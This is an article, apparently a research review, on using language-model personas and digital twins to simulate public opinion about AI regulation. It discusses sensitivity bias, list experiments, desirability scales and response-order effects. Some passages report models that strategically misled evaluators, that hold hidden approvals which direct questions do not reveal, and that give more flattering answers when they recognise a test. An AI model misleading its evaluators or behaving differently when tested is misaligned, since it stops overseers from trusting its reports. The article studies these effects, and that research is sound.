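For AI regulation, it matters whether the interviews cover related subjects. A person's account of their job, trust in institutions and politics may be a reasonable basis for predicting their view of licensing. Participants received $60 each for the interview and the first round of surveys, or about $63,000 in total. A government that paid this much could add a question on licensing to the interview, so the twins are worthwhile only if officials go on to ask them many more questions.

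### Opinions that fit together too well

Models from 2023 already had problems reproducing the relationships in survey data. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bisbee and colleagues, who had ChatGPT answer as 7,530 respondents to American election surveys and rate social and political groups from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). The average ratings were fairly close to the human ones. The researchers then used regressions to estimate how each trait, such as age, was related to the ratings when the other traits were held constant. Of the coefficients, 48% differed significantly from those in the human data, and about a third of the ones that differed had the opposite sign. An analyst could have concluded, for example, that older people feel warmer towards a group when they actually feel colder.

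More recent studies have consistently found that simulated answers simplify the links between people's opinions. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared 28 language models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions. The personas' answers had substantially more constraint (tighter links between opinions) than people's, and demographic traits accounted for much more of that constraint. The models also put too much weight on the main dimension of opinion and missed weaker ones. *Answering the persona, not the person* reports a similar simplification in Europe, where people's answers to its 15 questions varied along the equivalent of nearly ten independent dimensions and the simulated answers along only about five.

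The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens' political beliefs are only loosely connected, and that only the most politically engaged tend to hold the full set of views associated with their side. By that account, a simulated public consists largely of ideologues. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* compared simulated answers with real ones in three American surveys. With demographic personas, simulated opinions on unrelated issues such as climate policy and veterans' health care were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and most capable model tested, was the most extreme. It answered all of a persona's questions in one request, which may have encouraged consistency, but the result gives no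 sign that better models alone will solve the problem.

Some people who distrust regulation in general may still want licences for AI training, and some who favour strict rules elsewhere may oppose these licences. If the personas follow their party on everything, the simulation will miss these people, and a minister will not see any evidence that a bill could win support from both sides.

Kumagae and Kaneko developed a test that looks for missing people directly. They treat a respondent's answers to 100 questions as a single point and find the nearest simulated respondent to each real one. Their respondent coverage gap is:

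gap = (distance from real people to the nearest simulated respondent) / (distance from real people to the nearest other real person)

Both distances are the 95th percentile, so the measure focuses on the people the simulation represents worst. A value of 1 means the simulation covers the population as well as another human sample would. On the World Values Survey, six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.28. A program that drew every answer independently from the human totals, so that each respondent's opinions were unrelated to each other, did better, with a score of 1.16. The models also did worse than this program on the American National Election Studies.

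The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the program used the human totals and the models did not. When Kumagae and Kaneko corrected the models' totals too, all six models did better than the independent draw, but still worse than a simple statistical model that had both the human totals and the correlations between pairs of questions. Stronger models and more reasoning helped in some cases, but no setting tested matched the statistical model.

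### Adding variety without adding noise

An obvious remedy for overly consistent personas is to make their answers more random. A builder can raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or write a life story for each persona. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* found that these methods do weaken the correlations, but for the wrong reason: random answers weaken every correlation, including the real ones. The simulated people also stop agreeing with themselves, which the study measures by reliability:

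reliability = (variance between personas) / (variance between personas + variance within each persona)

In one survey, people who answered the same questions ten days apart switched sides in 8.1% of cases. With the usual remedies, personas based on the open model Qwen3.8-27B switched in 15% to 18% of cases, and their reliability was 33% to 59% of the human level. A client who ran such a simulation twice would see apparent changes in opinion when nothing had happened.

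The study, published in November 2026, proposes giving each persona lasting differences from its party instead. The builder randomly assigns a level of political engagement, a set of priorities among six broad values, and a position on each issue relative to the persona's party. One persona might be noticeably more conservative on taxes than others who share its politics. Following Converse, the builder makes less engaged personas differ from their party more often.

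The builder first sharpens each persona's probabilities to make its answers more stable, so that a 60% chance of yes becomes about 94%. The builder then shifts the answers until the totals for the whole population, and usually for each party, match those of a real survey.

With these changes, the Qwen personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases, close to the human rate. The researchers also compared methods at the same level of reliability, so that none could gain from randomness. On the same survey, the new personas had an error of 1.65 in the correlations, compared with 2.15 for the best alternative and 1.10 between two samples of real people. They had the smallest error in all six combinations of two open models and three surveys. Longer prompts do not explain the gain, because adding irrelevant details such as hobbies and routines left the error at 2.10.

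With GPT-6.1-Sol, the new personas beat the alternatives when the builder adjusted only the national totals, but not when the builder adjusted the totals for each party. The builder could not sharpen this model's answer probabilities because they are not available. The personas still react to how news is framed several times as strongly as people do.

The method's main results depend on party-by-party totals from a real survey of the same question, which would not exist for a new question about AI licensing. The variety in the simulated answers also comes from random draws rather than from evidence about individuals. If 15% of simulated Republicans support licences against their party's usual position, that figure may be realistic, but the dissenters were picked at random. An official looking for potential allies could not learn from these personas who those allies are or what would persuade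 them.

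## Social desirability and other response effects

People distort their answers on some subjects, but comparing a simulated public with a human survey treats the human answers as the truth. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, note that the earliest American election studies overstated turnout by 10 to 15 percentage points. They also cite a review in which 30% to 70% of clinically confirmed drug users underreported their drug use. Survey researchers have several checks for this error, all of which assume a respondent who has a private view, knows what it is, and edits it when somebody might be watching.

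### The private view and the edited answer

For a yes/no question, Blair and colleagues define the error, which they call sensitivity bias, as:

sensitivity bias = share who say yes − share whose true answer is yes

If 62% of adults tell a pollster that they favour licences for AI training and 55% privately favour them, the bias is +7 points. Under the theory, respondents have a reason to edit their answers only if four conditions hold. They must have someone in mind whose opinion matters, possibly themselves. They must also believe that this person could learn or guess the answer, that the person prefers a particular answer, and that giving a different one would have bad consequences, such as embarrassment or a fine.

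The theory also assumes that each respondent has a single true answer. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that this fails for people who have no settled attitude and answer anyway, as many people probably would on AI licensing. It fails more completely for a persona such as the warehouse clerk in Ohio, who exists only as a few lines of prompt and so has no opinion that her answer could conceal. The model computes a probability for each answer, but these probabilities change with the prompt, and no particular prompt gives the "private" ones. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of psychological tests on models, reports a continuing debate over whether such tests capture lasting patterns in a model or only statistical mimicry.

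A language model might still have something like a private view, and Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, points to experiments in which models strategically misled their evaluators. Uncovering that view would not help a pollster who wants to know what the clerk thinks. Digital twins are a partial exception because each one copies a real person who may have a private view, but the builder has only what that person was willing to tell an interviewer.

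Blair and colleagues compared thirty years of indirect measurements with direct questions and found that the human bias is typically modest, below 10 points, although it averaged about 14 points for professed support for authoritarian governments. Verasight's most elaborate simulation had an average error of 6.6 points, so a simulation's error can easily be as large as the bias these checks are meant to detect.

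### Interviewers, anonymity and desirability scales

The simplest check is to vary who, if anyone, hears the answers. A pollster might send interviewers to a random half of the sample and give the other half a web form. If 66% say they favour licensing to an interviewer and 59% on the form, the interviewer's presence probably accounts for most of the difference, and the pollster would usually trust the form more. Experiments cited by Blair and colleagues have found that an interviewer's race, gender and apparent religiosity can affect answers.

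A builder can write "an interviewer is asking you this" or "your answers are anonymous" into a persona's prompt, but nobody is present in either case. The promise of anonymity is only more text for the model to respond to. Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025), in *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, tested the effect of such a promise. They gave three models 5,441 personas with traits drawn from the American National Election Studies and asked ten of the survey's questions. For nine of these, they identified the most socially acceptable answer and measured:

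desirability gap = share of personas giving the acceptable answer − share of people giving it

For rating-scale questions, they used the average position on the scale instead. The average gap was positive for all three models, at 0.22 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, 0.12 for the larger Llama-3.1-70B and 0.19 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini.

Chapala and colleagues then added a preamble in which they asked for sincere answers and said that no answer was more desirable than another and that nobody would judge the responses. Researchers use such preambles to relieve the pressure on human respondents. The preamble increased the average size of the gap from 0.20 to 0.26 for GPT-4.1-mini but had no reliable effect on either Llama model. Chapala and colleagues suggest that asking for sincerity may have made the model treat the question more like an evaluation, but they did not test this.

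Another check is a desirability scale, a set of statements describing behavior so virtuous that few people can honestly claim all of it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) quotes one from the Marlowe-Crowne scale of 1960: "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake." People who claim every virtue are probably adjusting their other answers to look good too, so a pollster can check whether they support licensing more than other respondents do.

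In *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025) gave a six-question scale of this kind to 826 GPT-4o personas modelled on a sample of Spanish students. With scores arranged so that 6 is the most virtuous, the real students averaged about 2.7 and the personas 5.4. In five other languages, the personas averaged between 5.8 and 6.0. Almost all the personas scored at the top of the scale, so a researcher has no low scorers to compare them with. In five of the six languages, the personas' answers to the six questions were also too weakly correlated to form a reliable scale.

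A high score also means something different for a persona. A student who claims always to admit mistakes has probably failed to admit some, whereas the persona has never made a mistake or had the chance to admit one.

### Randomized response and the list experiment

Other checks let respondents answer without revealing their view. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* includes two of them, randomized response and the list experiment, among the common designs for sensitive subjects. Suppose a pollster suspects that people are reluctant to agree that "AI companies should be free to train any model they like". In one version of randomized response, each person privately tosses a coin, says yes if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. No single yes reveals anything, but the pollster can still work out the total:

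share who agree = (share who say yes − 0.5) / 0.5

If 67.5% say yes, the estimate is 35%. If only 25% agree when asked directly, the pollster would conclude that about 10% of people are hiding their view.

The method depends on a fair coin toss that only the respondent sees. If a builder puts the result into a persona's prompt, the builder knows it. If the builder instead instructs the model to toss a coin silently, there is no way to confirm that anything like a toss took place, or that heads came up half the time. If heads came up in 60% of cases, the same 67.5% would imply that only 19% agree.

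A list experiment needs no coin. The pollster divides the sample at random and gives one half a list of ordinary statements, such as "I have been to an opera" and "My town needs more buses". The other half gets the same list plus the sensitive statement. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. Because the halves are random, they should agree with the same number of ordinary statements on average, so any difference comes from the added one:

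share who agree = average count with the added statement − average count without it

If the averages are 2.15 and 1.80, the estimate is again 35%. The calculation assumes that people count truthfully and that adding the sensitive statement does not change how they respond to the others. Someone who agrees with every statement on the list reveals their view of the sensitive one, so pollsters choose ordinary statements that divide opinion, so that few people agree with all of them.

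This protection makes the estimate less precise. With 500 people in each half and a standard deviation of 0.9 in the counts, the margin of error is about 11 points, compared with less than 3 for a direct question to all 1,000. The ten-point difference in the example could therefore be due to chance. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 1,000 respondents is more accurate than a direct question only if the sensitivity bias exceeds 5.6 points. With 2,000 respondents, the threshold is 3.9 points.

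### A list experiment on three language models

A researcher can get precise estimates from a language model by repeating the question as often as the budget allows. Chupilkin ran a list experiment on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, asking them for their own answers rather than those of personas. The basic list contained two true statements (the Earth revolves around the Sun, and dolphins are mammals) and two false ones (the Earth is flat, and two plus two equals five). The added statement was that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model answered each version of the list 100 times.

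Adding the statement about surveillance raised the count for all three models. The other three statements also raised it for Claude and Gemini, but had almost no effect on GPT-5. When asked directly, Claude rejected all four statements, while Gemini and GPT-5 accepted only the one about surveillance. As a control, Chupilkin added an obviously false statement, that the Sun rises in the West, and the counts did not change. Chupilkin concludes that Claude and Gemini have latent approvals that direct questions do not reveal, but cautions against treating these as fundamental beliefs.

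The design makes that conclusion doubtful. A list protects respondents only if the count doesn't reveal which statements they agreed with. Anyone who knows basic science will agree with exactly two of the other statements, so a count of three reveals agreement with the sensitive one. A model hiding its approval under direct questioning would have as much reason to hide it in the list.

A simpler explanation is the wording. In a list of facts and falsehoods, "can sometimes be justified" may read as a claim to mark true or false, and many ethical theories would make it true in some extreme case. A direct question may read more like a request for endorsement. Placing an arguable but harmless statement in the list, such as "breaking a promise can sometimes be justified", would test this explanation. The false statement about the Sun makes it unlikely that longer lists get higher counts regardless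 of what is added, but it does not test whether the wording matters.

The absence of a gap is also inconclusive. GPT-5 answered consistently under both methods, but Chupilkin warns against reading this as proof that it has no hidden preferences. The consistency could instead mean that its training suppresses approval wherever the statement appears.

In a list experiment on a simulated public, the model would also have to assign each persona a view on every statement and then count correctly. If it overcounted by one in 10% of the longer lists, the builder would find ten percentage points of "hidden" support that no persona expressed. The builder could check this simulated estimate only by running the list experiment on people.

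### Three sources of presentable answers

Simulated answers can look too respectable even though no persona has a reputation to protect, partly because the model learned from answers that people had already adjusted to make themselves look better. A simulation that perfectly reproduced old turnout surveys would also overstate turnout by 10 to 15 points. Comparing it with another survey might not reveal the error, because those respondents may have exaggerated in the same way. Likewise, a desirability gap of zero in the test by Chapala and colleagues would show only that personas' answers are as biased towards respectability as people's are. Researchers can check reported behaviour such as voting against official records, but opinions on licensing have no such record, so the best available check is an indirect method, such as a list experiment, with real people.

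Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, can also make answers more socially acceptable. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning. The study described invented people, varied several of their traits at once, and estimated each trait's effect on the ratings. This method makes people more candid than asking about prejudice directly. In one experiment, about 500 Germans imagined being landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing.

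People rated transgender applicants about 0.2 points lower than other men. Llama-3.1-70B rated them lower by nearly the same amount before instruction tuning, but 0.05 points higher afterwards. Across the four experiments, the instruction-tuned models often favoured groups that people rated lower. All eleven models still showed stereotypes overall in a separate test with ambiguous questions, so the favourable ratings do not mean the models were unbiased.

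Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger polite responses learned in post-training, but they did not test this by training models themselves. The evidence also varies between models, as Mistral's model favoured transgender applicants even before instruction tuning. The untuned models gave many unusable answers. If post-training is the cause, giving the persona more privacy would not help, but a builder could use an untuned model or correct the results with human answers.

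The third reason is that a model may recognise a test and give socially desirable answers. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, first documented this with a 100-question personality test. They varied how many questions the model saw at once, starting a new session for each batch so the model could not see earlier ones. As the batch grew from one question to 20, GPT-4's scores rose on desirable traits such as conscientiousness and fell on neuroticism. The average shift was 1.2 times the standard deviation among people. Given five questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the material as a personality test more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the test was had about the same effect as showing it five questions.

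Those models are now old, but the flattering scores have persisted. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports that GPT-5 scored 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness, compared with a human average of 3.55, and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.04.

O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, applied a similar design to a persona. Four OpenAI models answered health questionnaires as "a random member of the public", seeing either one question at a time or the whole questionnaire. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the answers were healthier or more virtuous when the model saw everything. These are the average scores for GPT-4o mini, with published averages for people:

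| Questionnaire | One question at a time | Whole questionnaire | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety (0–21) | 15.8 | 7.7 | about 3 |
| Depression (0–27) | 17.5 | 5.6 | about 3 |
| Hazardous drinking (higher is worse) | 2.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Healthy lifestyle (higher is better) | 61.6 | 75.2 | 73.9 |

The answers to isolated questions describe a random member of the public as seriously anxious and depressed, which is a reason not to treat them as the honest ones. On three of the four questionnaires, the more presentable answers were much closer to the human average. The human figures are self-reports and may make people look somewhat better than they are, but are unlikely to do so by 14 points on the depression scale. O'Malley also notes that recognising a test may not be the cause of the difference. A longer prompt could push the model towards clinical language, and a mixture of positive and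 negative questions could pull its answers towards the middle of the scale.

### Why removing one error can make a result worse

Errors from these sources can cancel out. Suppose 60% of adults privately favour licences. The model has learned from polls that overstate support by 6 points, and it recognises the survey, which adds 3 more. The prompt also identifies the client as an association of AI companies, and the model's trained tendency to agree with its user lowers support by 9. The simulation reports 60%, which is correct. If the builder disguises the survey, the result falls to 57%, and the builder may conclude that the disguise did harm, although it removed one of the errors.

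Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out between questions. This is part of why Llama-3.1-70B had the smallest average desirability gap of the three models Chapala and colleagues tested, at 0.12. Ignoring the signs, its average gap was 0.18. The socially acceptable answer was also the more left-leaning one on all nine questions, so a model that leans left for any reason would appear to have social desirability bias.

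Asking in the third person worked best of the remedies in that study. When the prompt asked what "this respondent" would think instead of what "you" think, the average size of the gap fell by 0.06 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini, with no reliable change for Llama-3.1-70B. Chapala and colleagues suggest three possible explanations: the model may no longer respond as if it were being tested, it may stop adjusting its answers to agree with the user, or it may switch from playing a character to predicting a population's answers. Their experiment cannot distinguish between these, so a builder who sees an improvement does not know which error was reduced.

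Another remedy is to make the respondent choose between equally attractive answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (Okada, Furukawa and Bunji, 2026) tested this on nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, each playing 50 personas with assigned personality scores. Each persona took a personality test twice, once told to answer honestly and once told to make a really good impression. On ordinary agreement scales, the second instruction significantly improved all 45 scores (five per model). When the personas had to choose between statements matched for desirability, it significantly changed only four.

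The matched pairs recovered the assigned personalities somewhat less well, possibly because they produced half as many answers. A pollster could do the same for policy by asking people to choose between licences and public funding for safety research, provided both sound equally responsible. The experiment shows that models can make themselves look good when told to, but it is weaker evidence that they do so unprompted. Okada and colleagues could also check the answers against assigned personality scores, whereas a simulated public polled on AI licensing has no assigned opinions to compare with.

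### Answer order, labels and agreement

People are sometimes more likely to pick an option because of where it appears in a list. Pollsters check for this by reversing the order for a random half of the sample. Early work by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues cite, showed that language models' survey answers also change with the order of the options, and with their labels. The models' answers therefore should not be read as direct measurements of what a population believes.

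Randomising the order of the answer options works well when the order effect is small. If 64% of personas choose yes when it comes first and 52% when it comes second, the average of 58% is a reasonable summary. But a model that always picked the first option would produce 100% and 0%, and the average of 50% would look like an evenly divided public. The Korean simulation without personas may have done this on housing. A builder should therefore compare the two results before averaging them.

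Labels can mislead in the same way. Weeber and colleagues ran each rating scale in two versions, with the numbers in the same place but their meanings reversed, so that 5 meant "likely" in one and "unlikely" in the other. A model that always preferred the number 4 would appear favourable in one version and unfavourable in the other, and the average would suggest a moderate opinion that the model gave in neither. Chapala and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order. This is fair when comparing two prompts, because any preference for a position affects both, but that preference still affects each prompt's percentages.

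Some respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they see, which survey researchers call acquiescence. To detect it, a pollster gives half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 70% of one half agree that AI training should require a licence, and 50% of the other half agree that it should not. If everyone had a view and answered consistently, the two figures should total 100%, but here they total 120%. If acquiescence raises both figures equally, each is ten points too high, and true support is 60%.

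The same calculation works for a simulated public, provided the two statements are opposites. Salecha and colleagues found that negating every question in the personality test cut GPT-4's shift towards desirable answers by about half, so a habit of agreeing cannot explain all of the shift. Chapala and colleagues reversed six opinion questions, and the personas' answers moved further from the human ones on average in all three models, but the results varied too much between questions to establish a general effect. One of the reversed questions was not the opposite of the original. The original asked about a man working while a woman looks after the home, and the reversed version asked about a couple sharing both roles, so someone could approve of both arrangements without contradicting themselves.

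These checks can still reveal that a simulation is unstable, and a builder can run them without human respondents. The builder would ask about licensing with the options in both orders, with both sets of labels, in opposite wordings, and both alone and among other questions. If support ranges from 48% to 66% across these versions, a one-point margin of error is meaningless, as it was when reshuffling the facts in a persona changed the result. The order of the options can affect people's answers too, so a builder who wants to predict a real poll should not aim for perfect stability. Only an experiment with people can show how large that effect should be.

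A stable result can also be wrong, like the Korean simulation's unanimous answer on work and family.

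## Questions about AI risk and AI governance

When pollsters ask whether companies should need a licence to train the most capable AI models, many people answer even though they have never considered the question. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers non-attitudes. He drew on interviews in which the same Americans answered the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On an abstract question about the government's role in housing and electric power, so many people changed sides, in both directions, that most seemed to be answering at random, while only a small minority held steady views.

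Suppose 40% of adults have a settled view on licensing, and 75% of them favour it. The other 60% have no settled view and answer yes or no at random. A poll will find 60% support (0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 50%). If a preamble about accidents makes the people without a settled view say yes 70% of the time, measured support rises to 72%, although nobody with a settled view has changed their mind.

Other political scientists dispute Converse's explanation. Christopher Achen attributed much of the instability in people's answers to vague questions. John Zaller and Stanley Feldman argued that people hold several conflicting considerations and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. In all these accounts, the percentage a survey reports depends heavily on the question.

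A pollster can look for non-attitudes by interviewing the same people again. In the example, about 30% of the sample would switch sides the second time, even with identical wording. A persona usually gives much the same answer each time, so a builder who repeated the survey would see stable opinions even on questions where people have none.

Offering a "don't know" option is simpler, and it reveals uncertainty about AI even among politicians. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed elected officials in American counties, municipalities and townships. Among questions about AI's effects, the share answering "don't know" was highest for international conflict, at 26%. In the same survey, 52% felt inadequately informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

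The recorded share of people without a view also depends on the questionnaire. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 Americans about AI in February 2026. It puts telephone respondents who say they don't know in the same "no answer" category as people who skip the question online, and counts them separately only if the question offers "not sure" as an option. A low "no answer" figure therefore does not mean that nearly everyone had an opinion.

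### Two majorities in one survey

*Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports that, of 2,002 British adults surveyed in December 2025, 77% agreed that they felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits of AI chatbots and 70% agreed that they felt worried about the potential risks. At least 47% must have agreed with both statements. A company could truthfully report that most of the public are enthusiastic, while a campaigner could report that most are worried. Both statements invited agreement and offered no neutral answer, so a habit of agreeing may have raised both figures.

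The name a survey uses for the technology also affects the answers. Enock and Margetts point out that older surveys about "AI" captured views of technologies such as face recognition and targeted advertising, and those views may have little to do with how people see chatbots. In American polls that Hatz and colleagues reviewed, concern about AI consistently outweighed excitement, but many people chose "equally concerned and excited" when a poll offered it.

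Asking people to rate proposals one at a time can also give a different impression of public opinion than asking them to choose between proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed pairs of invented regulatory proposals to 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States, China and India. Safety-first proposals won about 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals about 44%. But when people rated each proposal from 1 to 7, even the less popular features scored above the midpoint. A minister promoting innovation could cite the ratings as evidence of public support, while an opponent could cite the choices as evidence of rejection.

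The same experiment found that people preferred government regulation to self-regulation by companies, and international rules to national ones, but only by about three points. On AI in the workplace, people had no clear preference between government and companies, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. A simulation with an error of six or seven points could easily get the direction of such small preferences wrong.

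### How quickly opinion moves

Hatz and colleagues surveyed 524 local officials in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys. These are the shares who thought that AI should be regulated:

| Officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely change the overall figure by more than six points. Differences in who answered may explain some of the rise, but the rise occurred in both parties. Officials surveyed in 2023 were also more pessimistic about AI's overall effects up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected good effects and 35% expected bad ones, compared with 22% and 55% in 2023.

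In more recent national figures, many people still don't take a side. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 Americans in June 2026 about chatbots and health. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% said chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, and 19% said they do more to help. For depression, the figures were 36% and 17%. The remaining 42% for loneliness and 47% for depression gave neither answer. A simulation that returned each persona's most likely answer could turn these results into near-unanimous opposition.

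### Few past polls to learn from

A language model can learn about a president's approval rating from thousands of published polls, but few polls have asked about licensing AI training. Verasight's January 2026 report, by Morris and Leff, suggests how much this matters. Pollsters and market researchers submitted questions, 2,000 Americans answered them, and GPT-5.2 answered as personas with the same people's demographic traits, politics and 2024 vote. On questions that allowed one answer, the average error was 12.1 points for politics and 23.4 for health care. Individual questions varied even more:

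| Subject of the question | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| Restricting Black Lives Matter protests | 2.5 |
| Whether capitalism works for the average American | 3.4 |
| Responsibility for the war in Ukraine | 5.3 |
| Whether workers skilled with AI face less risk of losing their jobs | 29 |
| Personal experience of inadequate medical care | 30 |
| Whether employers respect online degrees | 33 |

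These figures average the error over all the answer options, which makes large errors look smaller. If the question about AI skills had five options, an average error of 29 points would mean that nearly three quarters of the personas would have to change their answers for the totals to match.

Morris and Leff propose that simulation succeeds only when the model has information about how different groups see the subject and opinion divides along demographic or party lines. The questions simulated accurately in the table meet both conditions, so the results can't separate the effect of plentiful polling from the effect of partisanship. AI regulation may meet neither condition. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between political ideology and support for regulating AI across the seven countries they studied, although American officials do differ by party.

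The prompt may have widened the difference between topics, because it told the model to predict reactions to "a political survey" even when the question was which animals the respondent could beat in an unarmed fight.

Surveys about AI risk often ask people to tick every risk that worries them. Verasight's simulation failed badly on these questions. The personas never chose 24 of the 77 options, including four that more than 30% of people chose. Morris and Leff excluded these questions from their averages and advise against simulating them.

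Some single-answer questions went wrong in a similar way. In Morris and Leff's question-by-question results, every persona called an undergraduate degree "somewhat important" in the job market, compared with 43% of people. Asked how often they unplug from all their devices, 41% of people answered either "daily" or "never", but no persona gave either answer. Morris and Leff conclude from a regression slope of 0.82 that the model tends to avoid extreme percentages. However, widely scattered errors can also produce a slope below 1, and the personas' 100% agreement on the degree question is an extreme percentage.

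### Opinion after the training cutoff

A model's training text stops at a cutoff date, so the model has no information about later events unless the builder supplies it. Suppose a model's training text ended in spring 2022 and the model reproduced the officials' opinions at that time perfectly. A year later, its figure for support would have been 18 points too low overall, 25 points too low for Republicans and 9 for Democrats. It would therefore also have shown a party gap of 32 points when the real gap had shrunk to 16, and weighting could not have corrected these errors.

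There is little direct evidence on the effect of training cutoffs. In Verasight's most elaborate simulation, the largest error was on an event after the model's training, and adding a news briefing made the results worse overall. A briefing describes what happened, but not how many people noticed or cared. Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of the cutoff on questions about AI. A researcher could put the same questions to successive versions of one company's model, but those versions differ in more than their cutoffs.

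### Well-informed personas and a lean towards technology

The people who choose to write about AI regulation include researchers, company staff, campaigners and journalists. Nobody has measured how much of a model's information about public opinion comes from them. The best indirect evidence is in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), another version of the report on their 19 studies of digital twins.

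The twins gave correct answers far more often than the people they copied. When asked what charges such as a hotel "resort fee" are for, people chose the correct definition 52% of the time and twins 99.9% of the time. When asked which controls they would like over Netflix's recommendations, people picked an average of 1.9 options and twins 4.9. A regulator who relied on the twins would greatly overestimate demand for such controls.

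Peng and colleagues also conclude that the twins lean towards favourable views of technology. In one study, 999 people and their twins each rated four job postings on seven-point scales. Two of the four, chosen at random, said that an algorithm would screen applicants, and the others said that staff would do it. These are the changes in average ratings when an algorithm did the screening:

| Statement | People | Twins |
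|---|---|---|
| The hiring policies are fair and unbiased | −0.30 | −0.04 |
| The process will identify the best applicants | −0.33 | −0.04 |
| I will receive clear communication | −0.27 | −0.03 |
| The firm encourages social interaction | −0.59 | −0.09 |
| I would apply | −0.11 | −0.07 |

The twins reacted significantly less to the algorithm than people did on every statement except the last. But they also rated the fairness of human screening 0.42 points lower than people did, and their fairness ratings for the postings with an algorithm were still 0.16 points lower. A survey only about algorithmic hiring would therefore have shown the twins to be slightly more critical than the public.

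The twins may also react less to changes of any kind. In another of the 19 studies, imagining a stressful or painful situation changed their answers about a quarter less than it changed people's. That could explain some of the weak reaction to algorithms, but probably not most of it, since the effect on fairness was almost 90% smaller.

Privacy provides stronger evidence. About 1,200 people each read about one advertising practice and rated how far it violated their privacy, where 1 meant "not at all". Their twins did the same:

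| Practice | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| No adverts and no tracking | 1.74 | 1.00 |
| Adverts chosen to suit the web page | 2.66 | 1.00 |
| Adverts aimed at a group, with browsing data kept on the user's device | 4.67 | 2.71 |
| Adverts aimed at the individual, with browsing data kept on the device | 4.46 | 2.82 |
| Tracking across websites, with adverts aimed at the individual | 5.47 | 4.60 |

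People gave higher ratings than the twins even when there was nothing to object to, so general suspicion or careless answering accounts for some of the gap. The more important difference is that the industry's remedy, replacing tracking with group adverts, lowered the twins' ratings by 1.89 points and people's by only 0.80. A regulator deciding whether this remedy was good enough would have got a much more favourable answer from the twins than from people.

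Other results fit this lean less well. The twins supported government regulation of pricing 0.44 points more than people did on a seven-point scale. Peng and colleagues cite a study of digital ownership certificates as an example of the lean, but a certificate lowered the twins' rating of a luxury sweater's status from 4.81 to 4.44. The twins rated human ideas lower when told the ideas came from either people or AI, but by only 0.07 points out of 5. Overall, the twins resemble a well-informed person who trusts technical safeguards and also likes rules and controls.

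The twins were also more ideological than people. Support for regulating prices was lower among more conservative respondents, and the decline was more than twice as steep among the twins. A simulation that exaggerated the effect of ideology in the same way on AI questions would show a sharp left-right divide even in countries where ideology has little connection with support for regulating AI.

### Direct tests on attitudes to AI

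In the closest test of simulated opinion about AI, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues found the opposite bias from the hiring and privacy studies: four models overstated Europeans' hostility to specific workplace uses of AI. One of them, GPT-4.1 mini, is a smaller relative of the GPT-4.1 model used for Peng's twins. A builder therefore can't correct for a lean towards technology by subtracting a fixed amount.

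The European results on broad attitudes were better than the Korean personas' results on other policy questions. Several models ranked age and education groups in much the same order as the human survey, and some reproduced meaningful differences between countries. They also partly recovered which traits were most closely related to opinion. However, the human survey dates from 2024, so newer models may have been trained on its published results or on articles about them.

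*LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested whether language models do more than match similar wording when they predict survey answers. Someone who agrees that automated vehicles are safe will probably agree that they would feel safe in one, and a simple program can use the similar wording to predict one answer from the other without any knowledge of vehicles. The study used two surveys on automated vehicles and gave three language models about 20%, 50% or 80% of the known human answers. The models generally predicted the remaining answers better than two programs based on similarity of wording. That is encouraging, but a government with a new licensing proposal may have no human answers to related questions to give a model.

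The Collective Intelligence Project's test uses its Global Dialogues survey, which covers many countries but matches the world's population poorly. Agnew, the organization's research director, says the aim is to turn public input into technical evaluations of AI models. The test measures a model's accuracy, its ability to use new information about a group, and whether it does equally well for different populations. In an example about emotional bonds with chatbots, the model is first told that 70% of a group of young American women find such bonds with pets completely acceptable.

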